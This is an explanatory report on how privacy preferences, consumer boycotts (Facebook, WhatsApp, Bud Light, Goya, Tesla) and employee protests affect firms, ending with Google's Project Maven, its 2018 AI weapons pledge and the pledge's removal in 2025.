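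The pizza experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 95 percent of the students had already given at least one real address without being offered pizza, so the offer changed the behaviour of about one student in forty. The addresses were also university ones, which the researchers could check in MIT's online directory. Students who wanted to share a pizza with friends also had a reason to name them correctly.

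Students in the same experiment also chose among four bitcoin wallets, the programs that store the currency. The sign-up page listed the wallets in random order. When a wallet run like a bank account came first, 78 percent of students chose that kind, compared with 65 percent when it came lower. Only 12 percent chose the wallet that best hid transactions from companies and the government when it came first, and 8 percent chose it otherwise. The order mattered even for the half of students who saw a table comparing the wallets' privacy features.

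### Why the results differ

Shoppers in the Carnegie Mellon laboratory could compare privacy as quickly as prices, because the search engine summarized each shop's privacy policy in boxes next to the price. The MIT students had a harder comparison to make, because their wallets protected them from different parties. A wallet that hid transactions from the public, for example, might reveal them to a company. Many students apparently didn't think the differences were worth working out and took whichever wallet was at the top of the page.

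Reassurance can also make people less careful. MIT students who read an extra passage about encryption software were about four percentage points less likely to keep their wallet separate from their bank account, even though the software protected only their first message to the researchers and none of their later payments. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* that telling people more about privacy trade-offs doesn't stop them from choosing against their own stated preferences. Information worked better in the study by Tsai and colleagues, perhaps because they gave people a single score that needed no interpretation.

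The gift card study is most relevant to a firm considering dropping a restriction. If people resist giving up a protection more than they seek one out, a firm that withdraws a protection should expect more objections than a firm that never offered it. But the shoppers in Pittsburgh knew which card they held, while many customers don't know what protection they have.

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the *privacy paradox*. A common explanation is that people care little about privacy and surveys overstate their concern. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper disputed this in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of about 1,500 Americans. They found that 58 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. They argued that such people hand over their data because they are resigned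 to losing it, not because they think the exchange is fair. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy may value it less and sell it more readily, which leaves them feeling they have even less.

A firm can't easily tell resigned customers from indifferent ones, because both stay. But once privacy protection becomes easy to get, only the resigned customers are likely to take it.

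### What people would pay an AI assistant

People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their marriages, so they might pay more for privacy there than in a shop. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, which varied in price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then calculated the price rise that would cancel out each feature.

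| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For tasks that respondents considered highly sensitive, the value of keeping humans out rose to $15.24. These are large sums, but respondents did not actually have to pay them. Only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, although more than 80 percent were worried about how companies used their conversations. The estimates also exclude every case in which a respondent rejected both plans. Zou, who works at the marketing-software company Profound, describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

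About 60 percent of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and knowledge predicted the use of these tools better than worry did. Zou concludes that a lack of information explains the gap between concern and action. The causation could partly run the other way, because someone who looks for the privacy settings is likely to learn about the training policy.

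An experiment with real money supports the idea that people will pay for clear information. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a personalised AI shopping assistant. It increased their earnings but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. A comparison group risked a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, the same as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, the risk of a leak put off significantly more people than the risk of a surcharge. Participants also bid more, on average, for a label revealing whether the next assistant was safe than the label was worth financially.

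The experiment's label was perfectly accurate, but no real privacy label is, so customers outside the experiment can't distinguish a firm that restrains itself from one that merely claims to. Erlei and colleagues note that customers can't reward careful firms they can't identify.

Survey answers about selling data are no more reliable than answers about buying protection. Most respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) said they would not give a chatbot their personal data in return for more personalised answers. But in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), 67 percent of people were willing to sell their data from the social network X when researchers offered to buy it. A feature that protected sellers' privacy had no effect on their willingness. The studies asked about different data and different buyers, so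 they don't strictly conflict, but a firm would be unwise to rely on the first alone.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Most were affected only because a friend had taken a personality quiz. A campaign to delete Facebook spread quickly, and Brian Acton, who had co-founded WhatsApp and sold it to Facebook, joined in.

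Many people said they had acted. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) reported in September that 26 percent of adult users had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42 percent had taken a break of several weeks or more. Some of them will have done so before the scandal, and deleting the app doesn't close the account. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from late April, which MercoPress (2018) reported, a quarter of users said they used Facebook less or had left, and another quarter said they used it more.

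Facebook's own figures show no large drop in daily users. The company reported 1.45 billion for March, the month of the scandal, and quarterly revenue 49 percent higher than a year earlier (Facebook, 2018).

| March | Daily users worldwide | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.28 billion | 18% |
| 2018 | 1.45 billion | 13% |
| 2019 | 1.56 billion | 8% |
| 2020 | 1.73 billion | 11% |
| 2021 | 1.88 billion | 8% |

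In the year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook added about 110 million daily users, compared with 170 million the year before. If the scandal explains the whole difference, it left Facebook with 60 million fewer daily users, or about 4 percent fewer, than it would otherwise have had. The true effect is probably much smaller, because growth was already slowing. Daily use in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time at the end of 2017, before Cambridge Analytica was widely known. The rebound in 2020 is also misleading, since Facebook (2020) attributed increased use to people staying at home in the pandemic.

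Facebook's clearest fall in use came in Europe, where it lost 3 million daily users in the second quarter of 2018 while its numbers in the United States and Canada stayed flat (Fleishman 2018, *Facebook's Stock Just Took a Massive Hit*). Euronews (2018) connected the fall with the European Union's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect that May. The loss was about 1 percent of European users, and Facebook had made it up by the end of the year.

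User counts can miss a partial withdrawal, because someone who cuts their time on Facebook from an hour a day to five minutes still counts as a daily user. But Facebook earns its money from attention, and its revenue rose by 37 percent in 2018 and 27 percent in 2019, so any such withdrawal was too small to stop revenue growth.

Facebook's share price fell after the Cambridge Analytica scandal but soon recovered. The shares closed at $185.09 just before the news and regained that price on 10 May, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018). They fell as low as $149.02 in between and reached a record $203.64 in July, according to The Drum's *Facebook moves on from data scandal as stock reaches all-time high* (2018).

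Three weeks after that record, the shares fell 19 percent in a day. Bloomberg's *Facebook's US$120B Thursday loss worst single-day wipeout in U.S. history* (2018) attributed the fall to disappointing sales and user growth. Cambridge Analytica seems to have contributed, since Facebook told investors that giving people more privacy choices would slow its revenue growth. But Facebook also blamed exchange rates and its promotion of a new format that carried fewer profitable advertisements. The shares ended 2018 at about $131 but had recovered to about $205 by the end of 2019, above their price before the scandal.

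Leaving Facebook would have been a sacrifice for many users. In the autumn of 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100, and the researchers then paid some of the users to do it. A woman near Milwaukee told Consumer Reports that she always threatened to delete her account but never did, because her relatives' pages were the easiest way to see what they were up to.

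The US government imposed the largest identifiable cost on Facebook, far more than its customers did. The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order on privacy, and Facebook settled for $5 billion. Facebook set aside the first $3 billion in early 2019, which cut its profit for that quarter to $2.4 billion, from $5.0 billion a year earlier.

### WhatsApp's new terms

WhatsApp was easier to leave than Facebook, because people could get almost the same service free from Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit. In early January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access. The changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. Private chats stayed encrypted, and WhatsApp had been sharing some account data with Facebook since 2016. But many users thought Facebook was about to read their messages, and Elon Musk advised his followers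 to use Signal.

The first reaction was large. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that weekly downloads of Signal jumped from 246,000 to 8.8 million. Downloads of Telegram, another rival, rose from 6.5 million to 11 million, while WhatsApp's fell from 11.3 million to 9.2 million. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed its deadline for accepting the terms to 15 May. In May it planned to switch off features gradually for people who refused, but then dropped that plan too.

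Users therefore won a delay and softer enforcement, but WhatsApp kept the terms. Millions of them had gone as far as downloading a competitor, but they gave up nothing by doing so, because a phone can hold both apps. Someone whose family stayed on WhatsApp also had a good reason to keep it.

WhatsApp reported 2 billion users in February 2020 and had more than 3 billion monthly users by the spring of 2025. Telegram doubled from 500 million users in January 2021, around the time of the dispute, to 1 billion in March 2025. Signal publishes no regular count, but outside estimates put it at about 40 million monthly users in 2021 and 70 million in early 2025. If Signal's downloads had continued at the rate of that one week in January 2021, they would have passed 450 million within a year.

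Signal probably gained lasting users from the episode, which matters for a small non-profit, but it still had only about one-fortieth as many users as WhatsApp. Telegram's success is odd for a protest about privacy, since ordinary Telegram chats lack the end-to-end encryption that WhatsApp applies automatically. Many who switched were reacting to Facebook's reputation or following their friends, and had not compared the products.

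As with Facebook, a regulator acted long after most users had lost interest. In November 2024, India's competition authority fined WhatsApp's owner, Meta (formerly Facebook), about $25 million for how it had imposed the 2021 terms.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple has tried to turn other firms' privacy scandals into a selling point. In January 2019 it put up a billboard near a technology fair in Las Vegas with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." The slogan overstated the privacy Apple offered, because the company could then read most customers' iCloud backups.

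Apple went further in April 2021 with App Tracking Transparency. Until then, an iPhone gave apps an identifying number that let advertisers follow its owner from one app to another, unless the owner found the setting that stopped it. From version 14.5 of the iPhone's software, an app had to show a pop-up asking for permission to track. *Show me the Money* (Ayala-Gómez, Horppu and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a player refused, the maker of a free game no longer received the identifier it needed to match that player to the advertisement that had brought them in.

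*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) cites an early estimate from the analytics company AppsFlyer that put acceptance of tracking at "at least 41%", so up to 59 percent refused. Other firms reported much lower acceptance, partly because they counted people who had never seen a prompt. Still, many people who had never looked for the old setting turned tracking off when asked directly. This fits resignation better than indifference, but refusing had no visible downside for them, so a firm can't infer from it what they would have paid for privacy.

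The prompt also hurt Facebook's business in a way that angry users had not. In February 2022 Meta estimated that Apple's change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, more than 8 percent of its 2021 revenue, and its shares fell 26 percent the next day. Apple could impose this loss without a boycott or a law because it controlled the screen on which people chose whether to allow tracking.

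Apple's rules did not end tracking. Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that apps could no longer get the identifier without permission, but many still collected enough other information to recognise a phone. They also pointed out that Apple's definition of tracking exempted data a company gathered from its own services. This benefited Apple, which could still use people's activity in its App Store to choose which advertisements to show them there.

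Apple's advertising business grew quickly as a result. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's own search advertisements accounted for 58 percent of iPhone app downloads that came from an advertisement, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Some of the increase may have arisen because downloads from competitors' advertisements had become harder to measure. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for how it implemented the tracking prompt. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate.

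Nobody has separated this advertising gain from whatever Apple earned through its reputation for privacy. Analysts put its advertising revenue at only a few billion dollars a year at the time, while it sold $192 billion worth of iPhones in the year to September 2021. A 2 percent increase in iPhone sales from that reputation would have brought in nearly $4 billion, about as much revenue as the whole advertising business, though less profit. As in 2016, sales totals can't show whether this happened, because iPhone sales rose 39 percent in fiscal 2021, mainly because of Apple's first 5G phones. The advertising gain could explain why Apple wanted the prompt even if no customer cared about privacy, but it doesn't prove that this was Apple's reason.

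Apple also earned far more from another firm's advertising than from its own. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in the iPhone's browser, according to documents later made public in an American antitrust case. The default was valuable to Google because most iPhone owners never change it, although the phone's settings let them choose a search engine that collects less about them.

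## How long boycotts last where sales were measured

Facebook and WhatsApp reported how many people used their apps, but nobody knows how many would have used them without a scandal. Researchers can better estimate how a dispute affects sales of groceries and cars, because data firms record what people in different places buy before and after it. The estimated effects range from a rise in sales that was over in three weeks to a loss that was still growing after two and a half years.

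### Goya

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin American food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya products. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, measured the net effect with data on individual consumers' purchases. The boycott got far more attention than the buycott on social media and in the news, but Goya's sales rose by 22 percent. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Even if sales had stayed 22 percent higher for all three weeks, Goya would have gained only about 1.3 percent of a year's sales.

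Goya's sales increase came from heavily Republican counties, where sales rose 56.4 percent. First-time buyers accounted for 16.9 percent of sales, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), but they didn't keep buying. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks. Latinos, who are Goya's core customers and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

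Liaukonyte said in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that she had seen the same pattern in other boycotts, which typically rose and faded within two to three weeks. She was speaking in late April, when the Bud Light boycott was about three weeks old.

### Bud Light

The Bud Light boycott began after the brand sponsored an Instagram post by Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) compared the purchases of a panel of 150,000 households with the brand's sales and seasonal pattern in 2021 and 2022. Sales were about 28 percent lower in the first three months and 32 percent lower in the last quarter of 2023. In May 2024 they were still 28.2 percent below their level before the boycott, according to industry data cited by the market-research firm MSW (2024). If the reaction had halved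 every three months, the gap would have been under 2 percent by then.

The blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises a study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen of 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light, about 50 cans, in both 2021 and 2022. He compared them with households that mostly bought other light beers, because Bud Light's customers might already have been buying less of it before the boycott. The Bud Light households cut their purchases of the brand by 34 to 37 percent. They replaced about half of the missing volume with other beer and did not buy more wine or spirits. The estimate may be slightly high, because some households chosen because they had bought a lot in the past would have cut back anyway.

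North American revenue at Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, fell by $1.4 billion in 2023, mainly because of Bud Light, according to a CNN report quoted by Townhall (2024). The company still had record revenue worldwide.

Some of the lasting drop in Bud Light sales probably had little to do with anger. In Democratic counties, sales were down about 22 percent at first, and the drop then grew, which Liaukonyte and colleagues attribute to shops and bars giving Bud Light less space. Even customers who have forgotten the dispute may buy whichever beer took its place on the shelf.

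Bud Light also had no buycott to offset its lost sales. The company retreated from the campaign, putting the managers behind it on leave and running advertisements with traditional American themes. This lost it potential supporters without winning back the customers who had left. Good Morning America reported that the company's first response frustrated LGBTQ advocates and that the boycott then grew.

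### Tesla

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave customers reasons to object over several years. He bought Twitter in October 2022, contributed about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election, and then led the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated the resulting loss of Tesla sales, using monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each US county from March 2020 to April 2025.

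The estimate of lost Tesla sales relies on a change in trend. Before the Twitter purchase, Tesla sales were growing faster in Democratic counties. For every 10,000 vehicles on the road, the gap in monthly sales between a purely Democratic county and a purely Republican one widened by about 0.15 Teslas each month. Afterwards it narrowed by about 0.05 each month. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, Musk's politics changed the trend by about 0.2 Teslas a month, so after 30 months the Democratic county was buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than it would have. Applying this to all counties and adding up the months gives 1.02 million lost sales.

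A straight-line projection becomes less reliable the further it runs, so Gillingham and colleagues also compared Tesla sales with sales of other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. Each buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes the gap between them by two cars, so they halved the change they found. This method gave an estimated 1.26 million lost sales. Between October 2022 and April 2025, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars without the effect. By early 2025 it would have sold about 150 percent more, which means it was losing about 60 percent of the sales it would otherwise have made.

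Analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) doubted that the effect was as large as the Yale study estimated. The estimate implies that Tesla could have sold a million or more cars a year in the United States, but its best year there was 2023, when it sold about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many.

A more serious problem is that both methods attribute to Musk any shift from Tesla to its rivals in Democratic areas after October 2022, even if it had another cause. Those areas had already bought the most Teslas, so they may have had fewer potential first-time buyers left just as other carmakers were bringing out new models. The direction of the effect is convincing because the trend reversed for Tesla and not for its rivals, but the figure of a million cars is much less certain.

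The data end while the effect was still growing, so they don't show its half-life. Later sales give only a rough idea of how long it lasted. Tesla's US sales fell 7 percent in 2025, to 589,160, according to Kelley Blue Book's *EV sales crashed as 2025 ended*. In Europe, the company lost almost half its market share that year. But in the second quarter of 2026 it delivered 480,126 cars worldwide, 25 percent more than a year earlier, and ABC News' *Tesla sales rose last quarter* (2026) reported that Europeans who had been furious with Musk were buying again.

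Buyers may have been responding to the price. Reuters' *Tesla Car Registrations Soared in Key European Markets in Turnaround* (2026) attributed a tripling of Tesla's French registrations in March largely to cheaper versions of two models. In Germany, Tesla was still losing market share in August, and a study reported in n-tv's *Schlechtes Musk-Image lässt Teslas Marktanteil schrumpfen* (2026) attributed this to Musk's image. American figures are also hard to interpret because buyers rushed to use federal incentives before they expired in 2025. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) reported that total electric vehicle sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 39.5 percent lower than a year earlier.

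People still tell pollsters that they dislike Tesla. *Tesla brand sentiment* (Woo, 2026) reports that Tesla had the lowest net favourability of any brand in a November survey of 2,044 owners and prospective buyers of electric cars. Musk had spent more than $440 million supporting Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, and 43 percent of respondents said this made them less likely to buy a Tesla, while 15 percent said it made them more likely. Yet Tesla sold 144,094 cars in the United States in the third quarter, more than all other electric brands combined, according to Cox figures reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). Those sales came before the survey, so they don't rule out a later fall.

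Musk spent more on the 2026 elections than on the 2024 ones, so whatever Tesla lost in between did not deter him. Investors gave him little reason to stop, since by July 2026 Tesla's shares had fully recovered from their fall in early 2025. He may also value his political aims more than car sales, in which case a boycott would do little to change his mind.

### The average dispute

Famous boycotts are a poor guide to ordinary ones, because researchers study the dramatic cases most. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) examined 116 controversial stances by firms, using card transactions covering about a fifth of US consumption. They used each firm's earlier sales, and other firms' sales over the same weeks, to estimate what the firm would have sold had it not taken the stance. They inferred customers' views from donations to political groups and charities.

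When a quarter of consumers had heard about a firm's stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19 percent more at the firm in the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 12 percent less. Both reactions weakened but were still there a year later. The firm's total revenue rose by about 3 percent in the first month and showed no clear change after that. Only three of the 116 stances were more widely known than this. Most were less widely known, so their effects would have been smaller.

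If all customers reacted as strongly as these donors, a firm would gain from any stance backed by customers who account for more than about 39 percent of its sales, but most people react less strongly. Conway and Boxell also found that firms tend to take stances their customers and employees already share, so the average gain does not show what would happen to a firm that a government has pushed into an unpopular decision.

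| Case | Early change in sales | A year or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Goya | up 22% | no lasting change |
| Bud Light | down 28% | down 28% |
| Tesla (estimate) | small at first | down about 60% by early 2025 |
| Stance known to a quarter of consumers (estimate) | up 3% | no clear change in total |

### Why some boycotts last

Boycotts are easiest to keep up when customers give up almost nothing. Drinkers in blind taste tests on social media struggled to tell Bud Light from Coors Light or Miller Lite, and shoppers could find all three in the same shop. The Goya boycott also reduced sales of its beans more than sales of its adobo seasoning, which was harder to replace. Tesla's rivals were less similar, but most people buy a car only once every several years, so choosing another make didn't mean breaking a weekly habit.

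Whether other people can see what someone buys also affects participation in a boycott. Liaukonyte and colleagues found that people who mostly drank socially were more likely to give up Bud Light than those who mostly drank in private. Teslas are visible to neighbors, and some owners put stickers on theirs saying they had bought the car before they knew about Musk. Most people use chatbots alone, which may have made it easier to ignore the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT.

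The role of customers' politics is less clear. A boycott should spread more easily if most customers agree that the firm has offended. Tesla fits this pattern because its buyers leaned Democratic, but Goya's core customers also leaned Democratic and mostly stayed. Bud Light's customers were close to the political centre, and Liaukonyte and colleagues think such brands are especially exposed because almost any stance will annoy a large part of their market. Bud Light and Tesla both lost many customers and attracted few supporters to replace them. In Tesla's case, Republicans were less interested in electric cars to begin with, even if they liked Musk.

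Reminders keep a dispute going after the first news cycle. Musk supplied them himself for years, and each new statement or suspension at Bud Light brought more coverage. King (2011) found that continuing media attention can increase the disruption to a firm's market, which in turn slightly increases the coverage.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from a few cases whose outcomes researchers already knew. Nobody has shown that someone using them in April 2023 could have predicted that Bud Light's boycott would last and others would not.

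### Winning without a fall in sales

A boycott can win concessions even if customers keep buying. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King used newspaper reports of boycotts against US corporations between 1990 and 2005 to find out which firms gave in. He argued that boycotts threaten a firm's income and reputation through media coverage. Firms were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of coverage, especially if their sales or reputation had already declined.

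Activists win some concession in about one in four boycotts that get national media coverage, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because most small campaigns get no press coverage, and the concession can be much less than the activists asked for. The magazine also reports King's finding that consumers rarely change what they buy, even if they publicly support a boycott. This is compatible with Conway and Boxell's results, because new purchases by people who agree with a firm can hide the loss of customers who don't.

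Even a short campaign may change a company's plans if it peaks while managers are still deciding. Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan within a month of announcing it, with no sign that anyone had stopped buying iPhones.

King's one-in-four figure is probably too high for a restriction that a government wants removed. The Goya, Bud Light and Tesla disputes were about politics and identity, not safety promises, and no government was offering these firms a contract to ignore their customers or threatening to penalise them for listening.

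## Google's weapons pledge from Project Maven in 2018 to the Pentagon contract of 2026

Google's critics had a harder task than critics of Goya or Tesla, because the US military wanted the company's AI and could pay for it. In 2018 employees got Google to leave Project Maven, a drone programme, and the company then pledged not to build AI for weapons. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months, and signed its classified Gemini contract with the Pentagon in April 2026.

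### The drone footage

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The Intercept described a fleet of 1,100 drones, whose footage the military used to target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google's software did the first sorting of the footage. Kate Conger, who covered the dispute over the project for Gizmodo, told PBS News Hour in June 2018 that the software labelled objects such as cars and people.

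Google said at the time that the software only flagged images for humans to review and was for non-offensive uses. But if an analyst uses the flagged images to choose a target, the software has contributed to the strike, even though a person made the decision. Conger said some employees wanted Google to have nothing to do with the military. Others worried that a computer would eventually decide whether to strike.

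Google won the Project Maven work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, which helped hide Google's role. Most employees didn't know about the project for about six months. Word then spread inside the company, and Gizmodo and The Intercept reported the contract in March 2018. Conger had obtained executives' emails from the time Google took on the project. She said the executives had discussed at length how the public would perceive military AI, but had spent much less time on the ethics.

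In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen people resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company kept working on Maven for another nine months.

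### Why Google gave way in 2018

Google had told its staff that Maven was worth only $9 million. The Intercept found that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year, and Conger described it as a first step toward much larger military contracts. Even $250 million would have been less than 0.2 percent of the 2018 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A rough calculation suggests that a dozen resignations alone would not have changed the decision. If a fifth of the expected $250 million was profit and replacing a specialised engineer cost $1 million, Google would have had to lose about 50 engineers a year because of Maven before the contract became unprofitable. Both assumptions are guesses, but a dozen is well short of 50. Managers must have feared something larger, such as many more departures, difficulty in hiring or lasting damage to Google's image.

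Google had reason to worry about hiring, because few people could do this kind of AI research and the academics who signed the petition taught many of them. Greene herself cited the backlash. According to Gizmodo, which first reported the meeting of 1 June, she told staff that it had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven again.

The Maven case is good evidence that public and employee reactions can discipline a firm. Google had taken the contract willingly and expected it to grow, but gave it up after a reaction that one of its senior executives called damaging. Customers had not left in noticeable numbers, so the employees' objections and the publicity they attracted seem to have been enough.

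But Google could easily give way. It only had to let a contract run out, and the Pentagon had no obvious reason to punish it, because IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the work. The worst that followed was criticism. In March 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, and President Trump repeated the complaint before meeting Pichai. The Pentagon still bought from Google afterwards.

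### What the pledge allowed

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, listed the four kinds of technology Google said it would not build. One was weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. Another was technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google might still work with the military on cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare.

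The phrase "principal purpose" was open to interpretation. The ban would clearly cover a missile guidance system, but software that labels objects in drone footage is harder to classify, since its immediate purpose is to save analysts time, and Google had described Maven as non-offensive all along. So the pledge didn't clearly forbid Maven, the project that had prompted it. The surveillance clause was also vague. Kelleher pointed out that Google didn't specify the accepted norms, and that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time.

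A general-purpose model such as Gemini is even harder to fit under the weapons clause. Its principal purpose is to answer questions and write text or code, whoever the customer is. A lawyer for Google could have argued in 2026 that the old pledge permitted the Pentagon contract, although a particular use, such as choosing targets, might count as an "implementation" that facilitates injury. Protesters now want Google to restore the 2018 wording, but they would probably need stricter wording to stop a contract like the current one.

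Campaigners welcomed the pledge anyway. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, asked Google to support one publicly. In July 2018 DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, and its founders signed a separate pledge not to help make lethal autonomous weapons. The founders had also reportedly sold the laboratory on the condition that Google keep their technology out of military use. Many people who later joined DeepMind therefore had reason to think they would never do military work.

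### Maven after Google left

Project Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Google remained connected to it. In early 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers, without using Google's AI services. Walker wrote that the company had passed Google's internal ethics review.

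Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, became Maven's main software supplier. In 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, when American forces hit more than 85 targets. That year the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system, and in 2025 it raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion.

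The employees had therefore changed Google's conduct but had little effect on the military's capabilities. Their protest may have delayed the programme or made it more expensive, but nobody has measured either effect. The employees also wanted to keep Google itself out of warfare, and for a few years they largely succeeded.

### Back to the Pentagon

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The missing certifications make the pledge's effect hard to judge, because Google might have lost anyway.

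Google was soon selling to the military again. In 2020 it won a cloud security contract from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share JEDI's replacement, which was worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it gave its staff a version of Gemini on unclassified networks.

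None of the early contracts openly broke the pledge. Google had said from the start that it would keep working with the military, and storing files isn't building a weapon. But each contract gave Google more military income to protect and more employees whose jobs depended on that income. The 2018 protest changed Google's behaviour most in the first few months.

### Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

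The next protests were over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 to build data centres there and provide cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting off their services in Israel or denying them to a particular part of the government. This term weakened Google's AI Principles while they were still in force, because Google had promised not to cut off the customer even if it broke a restriction on use.

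Google told Time magazine that the work was not aimed at secret or highly sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Critics pointed to training materials, published by The Intercept in 2022, which showed that Israeli state bodies, including the defence ministry, had access to Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects. Both accounts could be true, since a customer may have access to a tool without using it for weapons. In October 2025 two Israeli publications and the Guardian reported another unusual term, under which Google or Amazon would use a secret code to tip off the Israeli government if a foreign court ordered the company to hand over Israeli data.

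On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where some occupied the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the protesters' count. The company said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its buildings, but the organisers said some had only watched. Pichai reminded staff in a memo that "this is a business" and told them not to use it as a personal platform.

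Google hadn't fired people for signing the Maven letter in 2018. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, and many employers would dismiss workers who occupied an executive's office. Still, after the dismissals, anyone considering a protest knew that the most visible kind could get them fired. Quieter protest continued, but Google kept its military contracts. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end them, Time reported that August.

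### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI Principles without the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it does not rule out any category of product.

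Employees objected, but there was no letter on the scale of the one in 2018 and no known wave of resignations. Some employees posted bitter jokes on an internal message board. The president of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents a small minority of the company's staff, criticised Google for making the change without consulting employees or the public.

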